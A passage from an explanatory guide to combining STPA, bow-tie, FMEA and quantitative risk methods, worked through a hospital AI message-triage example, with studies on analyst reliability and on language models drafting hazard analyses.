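The team now draws a bow-tie for the flagged queue. It narrows H1 to the top event "a flagged urgent message goes unread for more than an hour" and lists the lower threshold as a threat. The daily count can't serve as a preventive barrier, because about nine urgent messages would already be late when it arrived. The team therefore adds a faster alarm. When any flagged message has waited 40 minutes, the queue software calls the duty manager, who restores the old threshold. If messages arrive evenly and nurses read the oldest first, the call comes about two hours after the threshold is lowered, an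 hour before any message would be late.

The alarm then becomes an item in an FMEA:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timer restarts when a nurse opens the message | Software treats opening as reading | Alarm sounds late or not at all |
| Call goes to someone off duty | Rota is out of date | Nobody restores the threshold |
| Old threshold no longer has the old effect | Vendor has changed how the model scores messages | Overload continues after the manager acts |

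The timer fault goes back into the STPA as part of a loss scenario. The duty manager leaves the low threshold in place because the alarm is silent and the queue seems to be under control. The alarm is silent because nurses who are short of time open messages briefly to see which look worst, and the timer restarts each time they do. The alarm is therefore most likely to fail during an overload, and a test on a quiet day wouldn't reveal this. A simple fix is to keep the timer running until a nurse marks the message as dealt with.

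*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives loss scenarios a fixed form that makes this hand-off easier. Two classes cover unsafe commands, depending on whether the controller's information was correct, and two cover safe commands that don't take effect. The silent alarm is a case of missing information. Within each class, the team looks for causes that involve a failure, many of which an FMEA can supply, and causes that don't. A reviewer can see from an empty cell where the team has not looked. Thomas reports that the approach often finds unknown flaws but takes longer to teach.

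Combining methods also creates duplicates. The timer fault is now a failure mode in the FMEA, a degradation factor in the bow-tie and a cause in the STPA. If the hospital repairs it and updates only one of the three analyses, the other two will still show a fault that no longer exists. It's better to give each finding one ID number and one owner in a shared list, and to put only the ID number in the diagrams and tables. The list should also hold the only estimate of how often the fault occurs, so that nobody counts it twice when adding up the risk.

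Some words have different meanings in different methods. The SafeTeam Consortium, like many bow-tie users, calls barriers "controls", whereas in STPA a control action is a command. One colleague could therefore take "the threshold control" to mean a safeguard, and another could take it to mean the board's decision. An FMEA team can also underrate severity if it looks only at the alarm. It might give "alert arrives late" a 3, although the potential harm to the patient makes it a 9. Copying the severity from the associated loss avoids this.

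### Which order, and whether to go on

Going from STPA to bow-tie to FMEA suits a new deployment because each step narrows the work. The hospital, for example, wrote FMEA rows for only one alarm instead of every part of the queue software. The drawback is that the team spends its first days on the least familiar method.

An organisation that already has an FMEA, perhaps from its vendor, can start by matching each row to a command or a piece of feedback in a new control structure. A row with no match points to a missing part of the control structure, and a command or piece of feedback with no row points to a gap in the FMEA. After an incident, a bow-tie is a natural start because the top event has already happened. The team can then use STPA to study who was responsible for each barrier that failed. None of the studies described here compares the order in which the methods are used, so it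 is reasonable for a team to start with what it already has.

A second method is worth using when the first leaves open a question that could change the decision. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, experts scored new failure modes that language models had suggested for an automated treatment-planning tool. They gave the highest RPN, 360, to users skipping a quality check because they assumed the software had done it. The next highest were "responsibility silently deferred to others" (256) and nobody being assigned to check the outlines of organs and tumours (192). These scores show that responsibility is a problem but not who should have it, which a control structure would show. The researchers consulted two groups of users in South Africa, who explained that physicists check the plans and oncologists do a final review.

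If an STPA team finds that several of its requirements rely on the same piece of software, an FMEA of that software is worth doing. A second method isn't worth the time if every likely finding would lead to the same action. For example, a hospital that has already decided to replace its translation program doesn't need an FMEA of the old one.

### A version for two days

Many teams won't have time for even one full analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents. Staff proposed 19 topics, completed eight, and dropped seven because the participants had no time.

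A team with two days could divide them like this:

| Time | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | List losses and hazards, then draw who commands whom and what each controller learns | One-page control structure |
| Day 1, afternoon | Choose three control actions, find their unsafe versions and ask staff why each could happen | About eight loss scenarios |
| Day 2, morning | Draw a bow-tie for the worst hazard and write FMEA rows for the barriers it depends on most | Barriers with owners and known weaknesses |
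| Day 2, afternoon | Compare the findings with past incidents, assign actions and record assumptions | Action list, and a list of what the team left out |

On the first afternoon, the team uses Thomas's shortcut of asking the people who know the work why a controller would make a particular decision. On one real project, they answered in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, the hospital's 20 unsafe control actions would take five hours for a single class of scenario, so the team should cover only the eight most serious, in two hours. The hospital would probably choose those that involve setting the threshold, approving updates and assigning staff. A nurse, the nurse manager, a board member and someone who knows the model need to attend.

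The list of omissions matters because managers may otherwise take two days' work for a complete analysis.

### When somebody asks for a probability

Multiplying through the hospital's bow-tie gave one harmed patient about every six weeks, or eight a year. Each input is an estimate, however, and modest doubts about each add up:

| Input | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages the model misses each week | 3 | 6 | 10 |
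| Chance that the keyword rule fails | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Chance that the spot check fails | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance that the patient doesn't phone in time | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance that the call-back is too late | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Patients harmed each year | 1 | 8 | 52 |

All five inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Analysts therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The 90% range for the result is about 2.5 to 19 harmed patients a year if each input range covers 90% of the plausible values, the values follow a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that are multiplied together), and the errors are independent. If the errors tend to push the result in the same direction, perhaps because a staff shortage weakens both the spot check and the call-back,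 the range widens towards the range of 1 to 52 in the table.

This is a small part of probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries have used for decades. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to general-purpose AI in six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks them into measurable parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators such as benchmark scores, uses them to estimate how much risk AI adds, and combines the results by simulation. Experts supply a most likely value and a range for each part. A hazard analysis can provide the scenarios, but it doesn't normally include an estimate of the risk without AI, so someone has to add one.

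The result's reliability depends on where the inputs came from. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have very little data on actual harm from AI to check such models against. They have tested theirs mostly on cyberattacks and don't claim that it covers diffuse effects such as labour market disruption.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability from the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour can also change with further training or a new release. They recommend using broad bands, such as one for each factor of ten, and recording the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The hospital's range of 2.5 to 19 spans two such bands, which seems appropriate given how much the hospital knows.

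If barriers share causes, the team can replace the simple multiplication with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each event to the events that affect its probability. Jackson and colleagues value these networks because analysts can update them as new evidence arrives, but warn that experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated numbers. The networks also need many numbers. A barrier that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of conditions.

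The hospital is better placed than most because it can count its own missed messages and failed barriers. As long as the model, the patients and the staffing stay roughly the same, those counts are more trustworthy than an expert's guess about a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Judging a finished analysis

A reviewer can start by picking a few findings at random and tracing each one to a loss and to a named person who has agreed to act on it. The reviewer can also start from each loss and look for findings that lead to it. None of the hospital's seven example unsafe control actions leads to H3, in which someone outside the care team can read a message. If the full list has the same gap, the team identified the loss of privacy on the first morning but did not follow it through the analysis.

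Poor work often shows on the page:

| Method | Visible sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Effects stop at "wrong output" | Nobody traced the failure to a person |
| FMEA | After "more training", scores fall just below the limit for action | The team worked backwards from the limit |
| FMEA | Every row is about equipment or software | The team left out staff and their decisions |
| Bow-tie | Every threat has a long row of barriers | Policies and training are posing as barriers |
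| Bow-tie | The same staff or data stand behind several barriers | One cause could defeat them all |
| Bow-tie | The top event is already an injury | Recovery barriers have nowhere to go |
| STPA | Unsafe control actions have no context | Nobody can tell when the command is unsafe |
| STPA | Every scenario starts with something breaking | The team has written an FMEA in STPA's format |
| STPA | The diagram has nobody above the operators | Managers' decisions are out of view |

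A tidy analysis can still have missed a great deal, and a second team's independent attempt gives some idea of how much. The overlap estimate used earlier for the car-braking study can be written as:

estimated total = hazards found by team 1 × hazards found by team 2 ÷ hazards found by both

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the formula to two contractors competing for the same British defence contract. Midway through, the contractors had identified 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of about 84, compared with the 64 they had found between them. At the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which gives an estimated total of 47, compared with the 46 they had found.

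The final result is encouraging, although hazards that are easy to identify can inflate the overlap. The early gap arose partly because the contractors were designing different equipment. Even so, each missed an obvious hazard that the other listed, excessive vibration in one case and inadequate ventilation in the other. They gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 shared hazards, and two hazards were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Most of these disagreements came from differences in design, since one contractor used more toxic materials.

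At the hospital, two people who took no part in the first analysis could spend half a day with the same documents. They should write down their findings before seeing the first team's, and a third person should decide which entries match.

Analysts can also check the result against past incidents. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' FMEAs of antibiotic treatment with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, so leaving them out of the FMEAs is hard to excuse. The teams also expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This difference doesn't prove the teams wrong about frequency, since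 many incidents go unreported.

A team that reads every incident report at the start can't use those reports to test its analysis later, so it should set some aside. For a new AI system with no history, incidents from the process it replaces are the nearest substitute.

### How far analysts disagree

Scores vary a lot between individuals. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes separately before meeting. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. Averaging can hide such differences. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest RPN from any individual in one group was 320, but the highest average was 207. The person with the outlying score may be mistaken, or may be the only one who has seen the failure happen.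 It makes sense to score separately, discuss the widest gaps first and record any disagreement that remains.

Systems methods have a similar problem. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) checked whether STPA and two other methods gave consistent results when the same analyst repeated the work, and whether the results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton found weak to moderate agreement even among 30 experts, who analysed accidents with three methods. Agreement between analysts was significantly higher for CAST, the method that Leveson used on the Moerdijk explosion.

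Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different control structures from the same sources and found different hazards. They see the methods as a way to make such judgements open to inspection, not to eliminate them. A team should therefore record why it drew the boundary where it did.

Combining several people's work seems to help more than looking for one excellent analyst. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but their pooled results were significantly better. Specialists also judged that some of the apparent false alarms might be credible risks. Two of the researchers had written the expert analysis, so matching it does not prove a result correct. Still, the study is a good reason to add the second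 team's findings to the list as well as using them to estimate what is missing.

### Language models as analysts

Language models can draft an FMEA or STPA in minutes. The earliest published error rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), 64% of ChatGPT's answers about unsafe control actions were correct and useful. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) showed that general prompts produced more correct unsafe control actions than prompts written for STPA, but the STPA prompts produced more relevant answers.

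Later models did well on routine parts of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested whether a model could identify which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the STPA Handbook. The model's F1 score, which falls with both wrong and missed links, was between 88% and 100% on four systems but only 66.7% on radiation therapy. The handbook is public, so the answers may have been in the model's training data, but the researchers thought the model had found some valid links that the handbook's experts had missed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* also found models effective at working through a checklist of ways a control action can go wrong.

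Models are weaker at judgement. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared engineering documents written by models with those written by experts, and found that the models settled requirements too early, specified too much and gave estimates without support. Unsupported estimates are especially dangerous in an FMEA, because a made-up rating of 7 looks the same as one based on a year of records.

The most useful figures come from Nair and colleagues, who used four models, including ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to suggest failure modes. Of the 190 suggestions, the experts rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant, removed 67 duplicates and kept 79 that earlier human analyses had not included. The models gave these an average RPN of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mostly because the models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect. The models' scores weren't necessarily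 wrong, since nobody checked either set against incidents and some of the experts had helped to develop AI models. The study also didn't test how many of the 79 another meeting of experts would have found.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes how an STPA tool without safeguards typically fails. The tool may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record connecting a prompt to a result. A buyer could reasonably demand the safeguards in the paper's own tool. It creates a slot for every combination of control action and type of unsafe control action, which the model must fill or mark as not applicable with a reason. It also logs every model call, records the version, and blocks emailing of a report that contains errors unless an engineer gives a written justification.

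The number of unsafe control actions still ranged from 45 to 183 per system in tests with models from five vendors, so a long list isn't necessarily thorough. An early version of the tool also reported total disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. People comparing two drafts need to match entries by meaning, as the defence auditors did.

These checks don't supply local knowledge. A model can generate a scenario in which an alarm fails, but somebody has to supply the fact that busy nurses open messages briefly and close them again. Using a second model as the independent team is also risky, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

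### Assumptions to watch and events that reopen the analysis

Every analysis depends on facts that can change, such as "Nurses can read 1,000 flagged messages a week on time." Such assumptions are easy to forget once they are written down. The hospital already counts late flagged messages each day, so it can monitor this assumption by adding a limit and an owner. The nurse manager would tell the board if more than 1% are late.

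Other changes should reopen the analysis at once, without waiting for a measurement to drift:

| Change | Example at the hospital | What the team redoes |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Update flags more messages at the same threshold | Trial run, FMEA scores for the model, and tests of the barriers on its new misses |
| New tool access | Model can now book appointments | Control structure, with four new prompts for the new command |
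| New user group | A children's clinic joins the service | Losses, the definition of "urgent" and the test messages |
| New staffing level | Two nurses leave, cutting capacity from 1,000 to 700 | Threshold, and every safeguard that uses nurses' time |

Staff already seem to see change as a good reason for an analysis. In the trial in children's hospitals, a new or recently altered process prompted seven of the eight completed FMEAs, and reported adverse events prompted the other. The team doesn't have to start again after each change if every finding has a number and a list of the assumptions behind it, because staff can then look up which findings depend on what changed.

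Noticing a change to the model is harder, because a vendor that hosts it may alter it without telling anyone. The contract should require notice, but the hospital can also run the same set of old messages through the model every week and reopen the analysis if the scores change.
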